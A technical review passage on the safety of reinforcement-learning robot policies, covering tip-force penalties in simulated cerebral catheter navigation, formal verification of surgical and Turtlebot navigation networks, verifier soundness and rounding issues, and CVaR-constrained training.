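In *Reinforcement learning for safe autonomous two-device navigation of cerebral vessels*, Robertshaw, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation for the second stage. They used the arteries of ten patients for training and those of two others for testing. The reward dropped by 0.01 for each newton of force above 0.85 N at the wire's tip. The best policy reached its target in 96% of test runs with a mean tip force of 0.24 N, compared with 88% and 0.27 N for the same method without the force penalty. With a simpler reward that did not use human demonstrations, the penalty reduced the mean force from 0.29 N to 0.24 N,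 but success fell from 93% to 78%.

The penalty is weak compared with the rest of the reward. The researchers assume that a vessel ruptures at 1.5 N, and the penalty for a step at that force is 0.0065. The simpler reward also subtracts 0.005 for every step and adds 1 for reaching the target. If a policy pressed at the rupture force throughout a typical seven-second run of about 50 steps, its force penalties would total only about a third of the reward for reaching the target. The force never exceeded 1.0 N in any evaluation, but this was also true of policies trained without the penalty, so it is no evidence that the penalty lowered the highest forces.

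A year later, *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models* (Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studied the first stage, with a larger wire and catheter. It compared a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with one that learns a model of how the devices move and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. The reward contained no force term. In simulated arteries from five patients not used in training, the planning algorithm reached its target in 58% of runs and the standard one in 36%. The mean tip force was slightly higher with the planning algorithm, at 0.15 N against 0.13 N.

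A robot then ran both policies in a transparent 3D-printed model of one patient's arteries, under X-ray imaging. The planning policy succeeded in 17 of 25 runs and the standard one in 15, a difference that chance could easily explain. The printed arteries came from the training set, so these runs tested transfer from simulation to hardware but not to a new patient.

One task required the robot to enter the left carotid artery with a straight catheter, which an expert can't do with this equipment. The planning policy succeeded in 38% of simulated runs but in none of five physical ones. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that friction and device properties differed between the simulation and the physical model. Both also affect contact force, so the simulated forces may be wrong, and the team didn't measure force in the printed model. A limit on tip force would also miss some dangerous errors.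 In three of the eighteen failed physical runs, the device left the model at the point where the aorta would join the heart.

### A low mean permits a high peak

The 2026 study treats the planner's extra force as acceptable because its mean tip force is 10% of the assumed rupture threshold. However, rupture depends on the peak force, which averaged 0.55 N, or 37% of the threshold.

The 0.55 N figure is the average of the peak forces in 250 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16 N, so some peaks were higher. Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity can lie far above its mean for a given standard deviation, allows up to about 3% of these runs to have reached 1.5 N. The true share was probably much lower, and Robertshaw and colleagues write that all recorded values were well below the threshold, but the forces they tabulate are averages, which can't confirm this for every run.

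A similar calculation applies to a single run in the 2025 results. A mean of 0.24 N over 52 steps could come from eight steps at about 1.5 N and no force on the other 44. The measured forces were uneven, with a standard deviation of 0.35 N, larger than the mean. But the published ceiling of 1.0 N rules out the extreme pattern, at least in the simulated runs the team evaluated. That ceiling is much better evidence of safety than the mean, although the abstract reports only the mean.

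### Where the 1.5 N threshold comes from

Both studies take the rupture threshold from *Comparative verification of control methodology for robotic interventional neuroradiology procedures* by Jackson, Crinnion and colleagues (2023), who started from an earlier measurement that 0.15 N punctures a rabbit's vein. They divided this by ten as a safety factor and set 0.015 N as the largest desirable force. They then argued that human arteries are probably much tougher than rabbit veins, by an estimated factor of ten, and set 1.5 N as the limit for a successful procedure. The two limits differ by a factor of 100, and neither comes from a test on a human artery.

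| Force | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 0.015 N | Largest desirable force, according to Jackson and colleagues |
| 0.15 N | Measured puncture force of a rabbit vein |
| 0.15 N | Mean tip force of the planning policy, 2026 |
| 0.24 N | Mean tip force of the best policy, 2025 |
| 0.55 N | Average peak force of the planning policy, 2026 |
| 0.85 N | Force at which the training penalty starts, 2025 |
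| 1.0 N | Ceiling on all forces in the 2025 evaluations |
| 1.5 N | Estimated puncture force of a human artery |

The 2026 policy's mean force is "well below" the threshold only if we accept the estimate in the last row. That mean force equals the force that punctured the rabbit vein. The lowest limit is probably too strict, though. Nine radiologists who carried out the procedure in a simulator exceeded 0.015 N at more than 60 points on the vessel wall on average, and 0.15 N at about two. According to *Toward real-time autonomous navigation*, real thrombectomies perforate a vessel in about 1% of cases. If the simulated forces are realistic, most contacts at these levels do not perforate the vessel.

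A robotics engineer steered the simulated devices with a keyboard to provide demonstrations and never exceeded 0.80 N, so the researchers set the penalty to start just above that, at 0.85 N. The threshold therefore reflects one person's steering rather than a known level of injury.

A policy that stays below the rupture threshold could still injure the vessel. Smaller forces can damage its lining or make the vessel constrict, and about 2% of thrombectomies cause a dissection, which is a tear within the vessel wall.

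A single force limit is unlikely to suit every wire and every patient. Both studies use 1.5 N, but the 2026 study used a wire 0.035 inches thick and the 2025 study a micro-guidewire of about 0.014 inches. If both tips are blunt, the thinner one has about a sixth of the area, so the same force exerts about six times the pressure. Guo, Jin and Guo (2018), in *Study of the Operational Safety of a Vascular Interventional Surgical Robotic System*, note that the stress a vessel can withstand differs between age groups. Disease also changes tissue. *Endovascular Crossing of Chronic Total Occlusions Using an Impulse* cites measurements on blocked rabbit arteries, where the force needed to puncture the blockage rose from 0.61 N after two weeks to 1.52 N after fifteen. These figures are for the blockage, not the vessel wall, but they show how much one kind of tissue can vary.

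### Tissue retraction: proofs about position

Before the colonoscopy study, some of the same researchers had verified a network for another surgical task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) trains a simulated surgical arm to grasp the fat covering a kidney and lift it to expose a tumour. The study is an early use of network verification in surgical robotics. The network's inputs are the state of the gripper, the positions of the gripper and its current target, and the distance between them. At each step, it can move the gripper by 0.5 mm along each axis or keep it still.

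The team chose a fixed penalty for touching an organ or leaving a safe workspace, because they thought constrained training would harm performance too much. They then wrote eleven properties for approaching the tumour and lifting the fat, one for each side of the workspace that needed a limit. Each property requires the network to score the unsafe movement lower than an alternative.

Their verifier passes ranges of inputs through the network layer by layer to obtain a range for each score. If the highest possible score of the unsafe movement is below the lowest possible score of the safe alternative, the property holds. If the ranges overlap, the test is inconclusive. For example, if the unsafe score is x and the safe score is x + 0.1, for x between 0 and 1, the safe score is always higher, but the ranges 0 to 1 and 0.1 to 1.1 overlap. The verifier therefore splits the inputs into smaller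 pieces and repeats the calculation on each. With x between 0 and 0.05, the ranges are 0 to 0.05 and 0.1 to 0.15, which proves the property for that piece, and the other pieces work in the same way.

Splitting also lets the verifier measure the share of the input range on which a policy violates a property, which Pore and colleagues call the violation rate. It averaged 3.07% over the eleven properties for the policy trained with the penalty and 27.02% for the one trained without it. The two policies exposed the tumour about equally well. However, each figure comes from one selected policy, and the later colonoscopy study found that networks trained in the same way can differ greatly.

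Nine of the eleven properties had no violations, so the 3.07% average comes entirely from the other two, which had rates of 9.4% and 24.4%. The higher rate was on the side of the spinal column, one of the hard structures that the workspace was meant to protect. A policy trained on only three of the properties, including this one, had no violations near the spine but violated another property on 100% of its inputs. The team suggests that learning to respect some limits may make a policy violate others.

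The violation rate measures the share of possible inputs that lead to a violation. It isn't generally an upper bound on the probability of a violation, although the paper describes it as one, because a robot that spends most of its time in that share will violate the property far more often. In 1,000 simulated runs the penalised policy rarely entered the violating states, which is reassuring but not a proof.

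None of the properties concerns force. The team deliberately ignored contact with soft tissue near the tumour and considered only hard structures. The verifier couldn't have checked a force limit on this network alone, because no input describes the tension in the fat. Lifting the tissue another 0.5 mm might be harmless in one patient and tear it in another, but the network would receive the same inputs in both cases.

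### No proof yet for force in deformable tissue

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published proof that a learned policy keeps contact force under a limit in a model of deformable tissue. *SSP* (2026) has a similar aim and claims guaranteed safety for learned surgical policies, but its constraints concern behaviour and space rather than force.

Researchers do have force guarantees for soft robots with conventional controllers. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) converts a force limit into a limit on how far the robot may press into a surface. If the surface acts like a spring of stiffness k, the permitted depth is F_max/k. For an illustrative stiffness of 100 N/m, a limit of 1.5 N allows 15 mm, while 0.015 N allows 0.15 mm. The hundredfold uncertainty in the force limit for vessels therefore produces the same uncertainty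 in the permitted depth. Doubling the wall's stiffness halves that depth. The method assumes a robot that moves in a plane, surfaces that deform only at right angles to themselves, no friction, and a known maximum force. *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2025) limits contact force in a similar way, using a spring and a damper as an example contact model.

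Real contact is harder to model. The force is zero until the wire touches the wall and then rises quickly, and friction can hold the tip in place before it suddenly slips. A proof has to cover every order in which these events could happen. It also has to handle many variables. The simulator of Jackson and colleagues represents the catheter by 160 points and the guidewire by 120, which gives 840 position coordinates, not counting velocities or the vessel wall. Over-estimated reachable sets in so many dimensions would probably grow too large to prove anything useful.

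Both thrombectomy studies simplify the problem by assuming rigid vessel walls. CathSim, a catheter simulator described in *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025), also ignores deformation and builds one model of the aorta from 1,024 convex pieces. Robertshaw and colleagues defend the assumption for the arteries they studied in 2025, which are fairly stiff. It is less convincing for softer tissue, and a model whose walls can't stretch can't be used to verify any property about strain.

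Differences between patients create a second difficulty. A proof for all patients would have to assume the weakest plausible tissue, and if that tissue punctures at 0.15 N, the policies in both studies already press too hard on average. A proof for one patient would require that patient's tissue stiffness and puncture force, but measuring the puncture force would mean puncturing the tissue.

The robot also rarely senses the force directly. A 2021 review, *Robotics in neurointerventional surgery*, found that no commercial system gave the operator a sense of touch, although experimental systems used sensors in the catheter tip or estimated force from models and images. *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues* (2026) uses a network to estimate the largest force on the tissue and corrects the movement when the estimate exceeds a safe value. If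 the estimate is 0.3 N too low, the correction starts only once the actual force is 0.3 N above the safe value, so a proof would also need a limit on the estimation error.

The policies in the two thrombectomy studies receive no force readings after training, which makes them easier to deploy because the hospital needs no new sensor. Their inputs still give some indication of contact, since they include the last action and the position of the tip, and a tip that fails to advance when pushed has probably caught on something. In a patient, however, software would have to find that position by tracking the tip in X-ray images, and *Toward real-time autonomous navigation* describes existing tracking methods as unproven under realistic clinical conditions.

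## A wheeled robot without a map: how verifiers search a network for collisions and endless loops

A wheeled robot in a room is easier to reason about than a wire in an artery because it never needs to touch anything, and its laser measures the distance to obstacles directly instead of inferring it from brightness or an X-ray image. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used such a robot to test whether a verifier can separate good policies from bad ones when their test scores are similar. They trained 780 policies, each with a success rate of at least 96% during training. The verifier showed that 778 of them could drive into an obstacle or turn on the spot forever.

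### Nine inputs, 32 units, three actions

The robot is a Turtlebot 3, a research platform about 14 by 18 cm and 19 cm tall. It has no map. The policy receives seven laser readings with a range of 1 m, spaced 30° apart from hard left to hard right, plus the angle and distance to the target. These nine numbers pass through two layers of 16 units to three outputs, one for each action: drive forward 5 cm, turn left 30° on the spot, or turn right 30°. The robot takes the action with the highest output.

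Each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns its input z into max(0, z), like the last term of the toy policy. Amir and colleagues deliberately kept the network small, with only 483 adjustable numbers. An earlier controller for the same robot had 64 units per layer and five actions. The smaller network earned similar rewards and was faster to verify.

Training involved no cost budget. The reward at each step was three times the distance gained towards the target, minus 0.001, with a bonus of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 1 for a collision. The team compared three algorithms: PPO, which also trained the colonoscopy networks; DDQN, which learns to predict the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction; and Reinforce, which makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. The team ran each algorithm from 52 random starting points and saved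 the network at five stages of each run, which gave 260 policies per algorithm.

### Proving a bound by cases

A verifier has to cover every input in the precondition, and there are infinitely many. It therefore works with ranges, as the tissue-retraction verifier did. Marabou, the verifier that Amir and colleagues used, also splits the problem into cases according to what each ReLU unit does. A network with one input and two units is enough to show how this works. Let

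f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1,

and let the property be that f never exceeds 0.6.

The verifier first bounds each unit. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The input to the second unit lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second range from the first puts f between −0.5 and 1, which doesn't prove the property. For f to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first unit and at most 0.5 in the second. This is impossible because both units receive the same x, but interval arithmetic doesn't take that into account.

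The verifier next splits the second unit into its two cases. The first unit needs no split because its input is never negative here. If x is at most 0.5, the second unit outputs 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 0.5. If x is at least 0.5, the second unit outputs x − 0.5, so f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range of f is therefore 0 to 0.5, and the property holds. The proof works in the second case only because the verifier keeps x as a symbol, so the two x terms cancel. With intervals alone, the upper bound on f in that case would still be 1.

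The verifier handles larger networks the same way. Once it has picked a case for every ReLU unit, the network is a linear function, and a standard method called linear programming can determine exactly whether any input in that combination of cases breaks the property. Such a verifier is complete, meaning that with enough time it always returns either SAT or UNSAT.

Each of the Turtlebot network's 32 ReLU units has two cases, so a verifier could have to check up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Good bounds let it skip most of them by showing that a unit can only be in one of its two cases, or that a whole group of combinations can't violate the property.

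Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. For any α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz. Applying this to the second unit gives f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 0.5), and the right-hand side is at most 1 − 0.5α. This bound is 1 when α = 0, which is too loose to prove the property, but it falls to 0.5 when α = 1, which proves the property without a split. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α automatically and splits units when the bounds are still too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it took first place in the field's annual contest.

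### Three ways to collide

Only the forward action can cause a collision, because the robot turns on the spot. The laser sits at the robot's centre, and the robot's body accounts for the first 0.135 m of any reading. Each forward step covers 0.05 m, so to avoid a collision, the robot needs any obstacle straight ahead to be at least 0.185 m from the laser.

The first collision property is that the robot doesn't drive forward when the front beam reads between 0.135 and 0.185 m. The second and third properties are the same for the beams 30° to the left and 30° to the right. In each property, the other six beams read at least 0.2 m, and the target is at least 0.2 m away in any direction. (An obstacle at 0.185 m on one of the side beams would still be 0.144 m away after one step, so the collision may only come on the second.)

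The requirement on the other six beams leaves a gap in what the properties cover. Suppose the robot directly faces a flat wall at distance d. The beams at 30° hit the wall at d/cos 30°, or about 1.15d, so they read at least 0.2 m only if d is at least 0.173 m. None of the three properties applies when d is between 0.135 m and 0.173 m. A robot that approaches in 5 cm steps makes its last decision before impact between 0.135 m and 0.185 m from the wall, and the properties cover only about a quarter of that interval.

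Corridors have a similar problem. If a robot drives along a corridor less than 40 cm wide, at least one of its sideways beams reads less than 0.2 m, so no collision property applies. Amir and colleagues chose the 0.2 m limit so that the robot would have room for a better action, which is reasonable for an open arena. For a confined space, the preconditions would have to allow several short readings at once.

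### Linking one step to the next

A policy that avoids every collision may still fail to reach the target. Proving that the robot eventually arrives would require a map, so Amir and colleagues checked the weaker property that it never gets stuck turning on the spot.

This takes more than one decision, and the readings must be consistent from one step to the next, since an obstacle can't vanish just because the robot has turned. The team solved this by making the turn angle equal to the spacing between the beams. If the readings from left to right are l₁ to l₇, then after a 30° turn to the right each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before. The readings become l₂ to l₈, and only l₈ is new. The verifier receives one copy of the network for each step, with the shared readings set equal across copies.

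Three loop properties follow:

- The robot never turns right and then left, back to where it started.
- It never turns left twelve times in a row, which is a full circle.
- It never turns right twelve times in a row.

Two or twelve steps are enough to prove that the robot will loop forever, because the policy has no memory. When the robot returns to its original heading, it receives the same nine inputs and repeats the same actions.

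These properties also cover every way the robot could turn on the spot forever. There are twelve headings, and the policy always makes the same choice at each one. If the robot never drives forward, it either keeps turning in the same direction or ends up alternating between two neighbouring headings. A policy that never drives forward therefore fails at least one of the six checks.

The link between steps makes the queries much easier. Twelve separate steps would have 12 × 9 = 108 inputs, but tying the readings together leaves only 14 free numbers: twelve distances around the circle, plus the angle and distance to the target. The proof depends on exact 30° turns and on obstacles that do not move. On a real floor, a slight wheel slip changes where the beams land, which may free the robot from a loop or trap it in one that the verifier excluded.

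### 778 failures out of 780

Checking six properties on each of 780 policies required 4,680 queries, and Marabou had up to 12 hours for each query. The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 per algorithm, for which Marabou found a violation. The number of queries that ended without an answer is in brackets.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead: do not drive forward | 248 | 254 | 197 |
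| Obstacle ahead to the left: do not drive forward | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Obstacle ahead to the right: do not drive forward | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| No endless right-left turning | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| No endless left circle | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| No endless right circle | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |
| **Policies that satisfy all six** | **0** | **0** | **2** |

In total, 752 policies violated at least one collision property. Only two satisfied all six properties, an even lower yield than the colonoscopy study's three in 600.

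These numbers don't measure how often the policies crash, because the verifier may choose any combination of readings, including ones that few real rooms would produce. In one example, adding an obstacle 30° to the robot's left broke an endless loop, and the robot then reached its target. But Amir and colleagues reproduced collisions and loops on the physical robot, so the failures are not just a quirk of the encoding. The policies weren't flawless in training either, since a 96% success rate allows one failed episode in 25.

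Solving time rose steeply with the number of steps. Single-step queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes and twelve-step queries hours. A twelve-step query contains twelve copies of the network and therefore 384 ReLU units. Overall, 9.6% of queries timed out. All of these were twelve-step queries, nearly three in ten of which timed out.

Unanswered queries make some of the comparisons uncertain. Amir and colleagues report that 44.8% of the DDQN policies' circle queries ended in a violation, but that figure excludes the more than half that went unanswered. Depending on the missing answers, the true figure could be from 22% to 73%.

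Longer training didn't always help either. The team found 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO in which a network avoided endless circles at one point in training but lost this ability later. A proof about one version of a network therefore doesn't carry over to the next, even if the network has had only a little more training.

### The margin behind "holds"

The two successful policies may not be as safe as they seem, because in the collision queries a violation counted only if the forward output beat both other outputs by a set margin. The three algorithms produce outputs on very different scales, so the team set a separate margin for each to compare them fairly. Each margin was the 75th percentile of the gap between the highest and second-highest outputs, measured over about 4,000 ordinary decisions per algorithm.

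A typical policy therefore makes three quarters of its ordinary decisions by less than the margin. The robot takes the action with the highest output, however small the difference, so a policy can pass the collision checks and still drive into an obstacle if the forward action's output never exceeds the others by more than the margin. The margin makes the finding stronger for the 752 policies that failed, because they choose the harmful action decisively, but weaker for the two that passed. Anyone who wanted to deploy one of those two should repeat the collision queries with no margin, which would take seconds.

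### Comparison with a gradient attack

A gradient attack can also look for violations, and it takes less computation than a verifier. It starts from one input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most increases the output of the harmful action. With the same margin, the attack found 1,421 collision violations, while the verifier found 2,126. The difference was largest for DDQN, where the attack found 53% of the violations, and smallest for Reinforce, where it found 88%.

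The attack was fairly weak, though. It started only from the centre of the permitted ranges and took 40 steps of 0.01, so no input could change by more than 0.4. The target's angle runs from 0 to 1 on the network's scale, so the attack could never reach the outer tenth at either end. Attacks with many starting points are common. For one set of queries in the verification competition, the proposers first removed the easy cases with an attack that restarted 1,000 times. A stronger attack would probably have closed part of the gap on the Turtlebot, but it couldn't have proved any policy safe.

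### Bravery as a check on caution

A policy can satisfy all six properties and still keep so far from obstacles that it takes long detours or never arrives. To detect this, Amir and colleagues used the verifier to find how close an obstacle can be before the policy no longer drives towards it, even though the other beams show open space and driving forward is safe. They started with the interval between 0.18 m and 1 m and halved it until they knew the distance to within 1 cm, which takes about seven queries. They call the inverse of this distance the policy's bravery.

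One of the two remaining policies could drive forward with an obstacle just over 0.42 m ahead, whereas the other never did so with less than 0.88 m. The larger clearance may only lengthen routes in an open room, but in a narrow building the robot would probably stop well short of a side passage at the end of a corridor, or of a target close to a wall.

Unlike average path length in a simulator, the bravery score doesn't depend on which rooms the team built. A high score is desirable only in a policy that has passed the collision checks, because a policy that drives into walls would score highest.

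### A chair leg between two beams

All these results concern the sensor readings, and the seven beams can miss obstacles that fit between them. At 1 m, neighbouring beams are 2 × sin 15° ≈ 0.52 m apart. Even at 0.185 m, where the collision properties apply, the gap is almost 0.1 m.

A chair leg 3 cm thick, with its centre 0.185 m from the laser, can stand halfway between the front beam and its neighbour without any beam touching it. The leg is then 4.8 cm to the side of the robot's centreline, and the robot is about 18 cm wide, so it will hit the leg if it keeps driving forward. But all seven beams may read 1 m, which gives the network the same inputs as in an empty room, where driving forward is correct. The robot can therefore hit the leg even if all six properties hold without exception.

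The Turtlebot's laser scans all the way round, with a range of 3.5 m, but the policy discards most of this information. A simple improvement would be to give the network the shortest reading in each 30° sector instead of a single beam. The network would still have nine inputs, and a 30° turn would still shift every reading by one place, so the loop queries would still work. The policies would need retraining, and someone would have to check that the laser's resolution is fine enough to detect a chair leg.

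### Using violations during training

Training 780 policies and keeping two is wasteful, so some of the same researchers began to use the properties during training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) turns three kinds of bad behaviour into costs for PPO-Lagrangian: turning back and forth, turning more than 180° in one direction, and turning away when the path to the target is clear. For each behaviour, a short program tracks the robot's actions and marks certain next actions as blocked, and the cost rises by 1 whenever the policy picks one of them. Engineers can therefore write costs as readable rules. Corsi and colleagues claim that verification showed their robots to be safe in any environment, but this is too broad, because a policy with only seven laser readings can miss an obstacle as thin as a chair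 leg.

A cost of this kind still appears only after the robot has done something wrong. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, used a signal that also covers the situations around each mistake. They wrote properties such as "if an obstacle is close in front, do not go forward" for a Turtlebot with eleven laser readings. Whenever the robot meets a property's precondition, the training program estimates the current policy's violation rate under that precondition (the measure used in the tissue-retraction study) and subtracts it from the reward. If the robot has a collision that no property covers, the program creates a new property from the action that caused the collision and a small region around the robot's state at the time.

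Computing the rate exactly took an average of 157 seconds, far too long for a calculation that training repeats constantly. Running 10,000 random inputs through the network took 0.06 seconds and gave an average rate of 76.2%, compared with the exact 76.5%.

The next table shows results in a simulated arena that the policies hadn't seen in training. The robot can pass through the arena's obstacles at a cost. The figures are averages for the best policies from each training run, and the last column is the cost divided by the number of goals.

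| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Cost per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 5.2 |
| PPO with a penalty for each collision | 6.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| PPO with the violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 2.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.5 | 18.2 | 7.3 |

With the violation penalty, the robot had about the same collision cost as with PPO-Lagrangian but reached three times as many goals. This is a good result for a method that needs no cost budget, although someone still has to write most of the properties by hand.

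The formal check after training was less favourable. Marchesini and colleagues computed the exact violation rates for three properties and added them. With fixed obstacles, the total was 1.11 for the violation penalty and 1.21 for the ordinary collision penalty. With moving obstacles, the totals were 0.31 and 0.44. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. On the property about obstacles in front, PPO-Lagrangian did better than the violation penalty in both settings. No method reduced the average violation of any property to zero, so a verifier is still needed after training with penalties.

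### How large a network can be

Amir and colleagues expected their approach to scale as verifiers improved, and the annual verification competition gives some idea of the progress. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list test networks with from 100 parameters to 138 million, compared with 483 in the Turtlebot policy. The range was the same in 2026. Verifiers are also expected to work faster now. When a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, with about 13,000 parameters each, was first verified, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds per query on these networks.

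The difficulty of a query depends as much on its precondition as on the size of the network. Some queries for the 138-million-parameter image classifier let only one pixel change. Another set of queries concerns networks that recognise indoor objects as a robot's camera moves, with movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The Turtlebot's collision properties, by contrast, let eight of the nine inputs vary over most or all of their range.

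A better guide for robot controllers is a set of competition problems called cersyve, whose properties must hold for every state of a simulated system within given bounds. These networks have two to six inputs and only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, even though they include the robot's motion as well as its controller. (Proofs that include the motion are the subject of the hallway case below.)

A problem's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that the tools can solve it, either. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With 1,000 seconds per query, the tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 queries. On the worst of the six networks, it ran out of time on 14% of queries.

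Verifiers can have bugs, like any other program. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Some of its test problems have known answers or contain counterexamples that are hard to find, which can expose a tool that returns UNSAT too readily. This kind of testing is becoming more important. The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Another entrant, SobolBox, sometimes returns UNSAT based on sampling, which its developer describes as unsound. A robot's designer should therefore check whether a tool has proved an UNSAT answer before relying on it.

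### The network on the robot is not quite the network in the proof

Even a correct proof is usually about an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. A robot's computer rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent the next whole number. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

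According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that current verifiers produce. The paper proposes verifying the software that runs the network, including its rounding. This requires details that the usual file formats for networks leave out, such as how the software carries out each operation.

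*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that a more precise verifier doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network is not mathematically identical to the one the verifier checks. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time, so the output can depend on the machine. An attacker could exploit this by building a network that behaves well in the verifier's idealised version but badly on a particular device. This is a serious concern for a network from an untrusted supplier, but less so for a small policy that a team has trained itself.

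The competition's rules also account for rounding. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the precondition by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the precondition exactly. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against a tool that answered UNSAT.

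For the Turtlebot, a simple way to protect against ordinary rounding errors is to prove slightly more than necessary. The verifier can show that when an obstacle is close, the forward output is always at least 0.001 below the best turn, rather than just that it is never the highest. Rounding errors smaller than that can't change the robot's choice, and in a network with 483 parameters they should be much smaller. The published proofs lack this protection because they allow the forward action to win by a small amount.

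## Training against the worst episodes and checking the policy under sensor noise

The Turtlebot proofs guarantee nothing when a laser reading is wrong, and the robot's training set no limit on harm. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) address both problems with a similar robot in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. They limit harm in the policy's worst episodes during training, then compute bounds on the actions the finished network could output if its inputs were slightly off. With their method, VIA, the simulated robot collided in 1.7% of runs, the lowest rate of the seven methods compared. A physical robot collided in 8.0% of runs, but the safety measure they propose stayed at about 99%.

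### What the worst tenth costs

The cost here is 1 for every step the robot spends less than 0.5 m from an obstacle. Suppose that ten episodes cost

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 28.

A policy whose cost varies between episodes but averages 4 has the same expected cost as a policy that costs exactly 4 in every episode, so a limit on expected cost either allows both or rules out both.

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost c such that at least a fraction α of episodes cost c or less. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction 1 − α of episodes. Suppose the three highest costs among ten episodes are 3, 6 and 28. At α = 0.9, the VaR is 6, because nine of the ten episodes cost 6 or less, and the CVaR is 28, the cost of the worst episode. If that episode cost 300 instead, the VaR would still be 6, but the CVaR would rise to 300. At α = 0.8, with the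 original costs, the VaR is 3 and the CVaR is (6 + 28)/2 = 17.

He and colleagues define CVaR by an equivalent formula:

CVaR_α(C) = min over u of [u + E[max(0, C − u)]/(1 − α)].

At u = 6, only the last episode exceeds u, by 22, so the average excess over the ten episodes is 2.2 and the formula gives 6 + 2.2/0.1 = 28. A lower u gives a larger result, such as 31 at u = 3. The CVaR is the minimum over all values of u, which is 28 here.

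They set α to 0.9 and the CVaR limit to 10. This is much stricter than a limit of 10 on the mean, which would allow one run in ten to spend 100 steps close to obstacles. The CVaR limit allows at most one run in a hundred to do so.

The limit still doesn't bound collisions. In this simulation, coming within 0.4 m of an obstacle counts as a collision and ends the episode, so a robot that drives straight at a cylinder incurs cost only between 0.5 m and 0.4 m. The smaller TurtleBot3 has a top speed of 0.22 m/s according to its maker, ROBOTIS, so at top speed it crosses those 10 cm in less than half a second. If it makes 20 or fewer decisions a second, the crash incurs a cost below 10, and a policy that crashed this way in every run would satisfy the limit. (He and colleagues' computing times imply about 91 steps per run. At 20 steps a second, such a run would cover only about 1 m, so the true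 rate is probably lower.) The incentive to avoid crashing must come mainly from the reward, since a crash ends the episode before the robot reaches its goal.

### How the training works

VIA builds on TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm for actions that vary continuously, here forward speed and turning speed. TD3 reuses stored steps from earlier versions of the policy, so it usually needs fewer new episodes than PPO. It also trains two networks, called critics, to estimate an action's future reward, and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating it.

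A policy trained to limit CVaR needs the cost so far as an input. Two runs can reach the same spot, one with no cost and one with a cost of 9, and only the second is close to being among the worst tenth. *Saute RL* (2022) traces this idea to Ott and Bäuerle, who showed that the best policy for an unconstrained CVaR problem must depend on the accumulated cost. It adds that the theory may have a gap when CVaR is a constraint. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), Chow and colleagues track the running cost so that the algorithm can work out the value of a state from the value of the next one, as reinforcement learning normally does.

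In VIA, this extra input is a remaining budget e. It starts each episode at u, the current estimate of the VaR, and changes after each step according to

e ← (e − C)/γ, with γ = 0.99.

With u = 6, one step near an obstacle reduces the budget to 5/0.99, or about 5.05. Dividing by γ makes later costs count for less. After 91 steps without any cost, the budget grows from 6 to about 15, and a step near an obstacle counts 40% as much as it would have at the start. He and colleagues call this effect mild.

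A separate cost critic predicts a range of possible future costs instead of their mean. It outputs a list of quantiles, each of which is the cost that a given share of outcomes would stay below. The network builds the list by adding nonnegative increments to a starting value, so the quantiles are always in order. The estimated tail cost is the average of the quantiles at or above the remaining budget e. If the critic predicts 0, 1, 2, 5 and 12 and e is 4, the tail cost is (5 + 12)/2 = 8.5. The policy trains on the predicted reward minus λ times this tail cost, where λ is a penalty weight as in the Lagrangian method.

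After every 70 episodes, the program updates u by counting how many of them cost at least u:

u ← u + β([share of episodes with C ≥ u] − 0.1).

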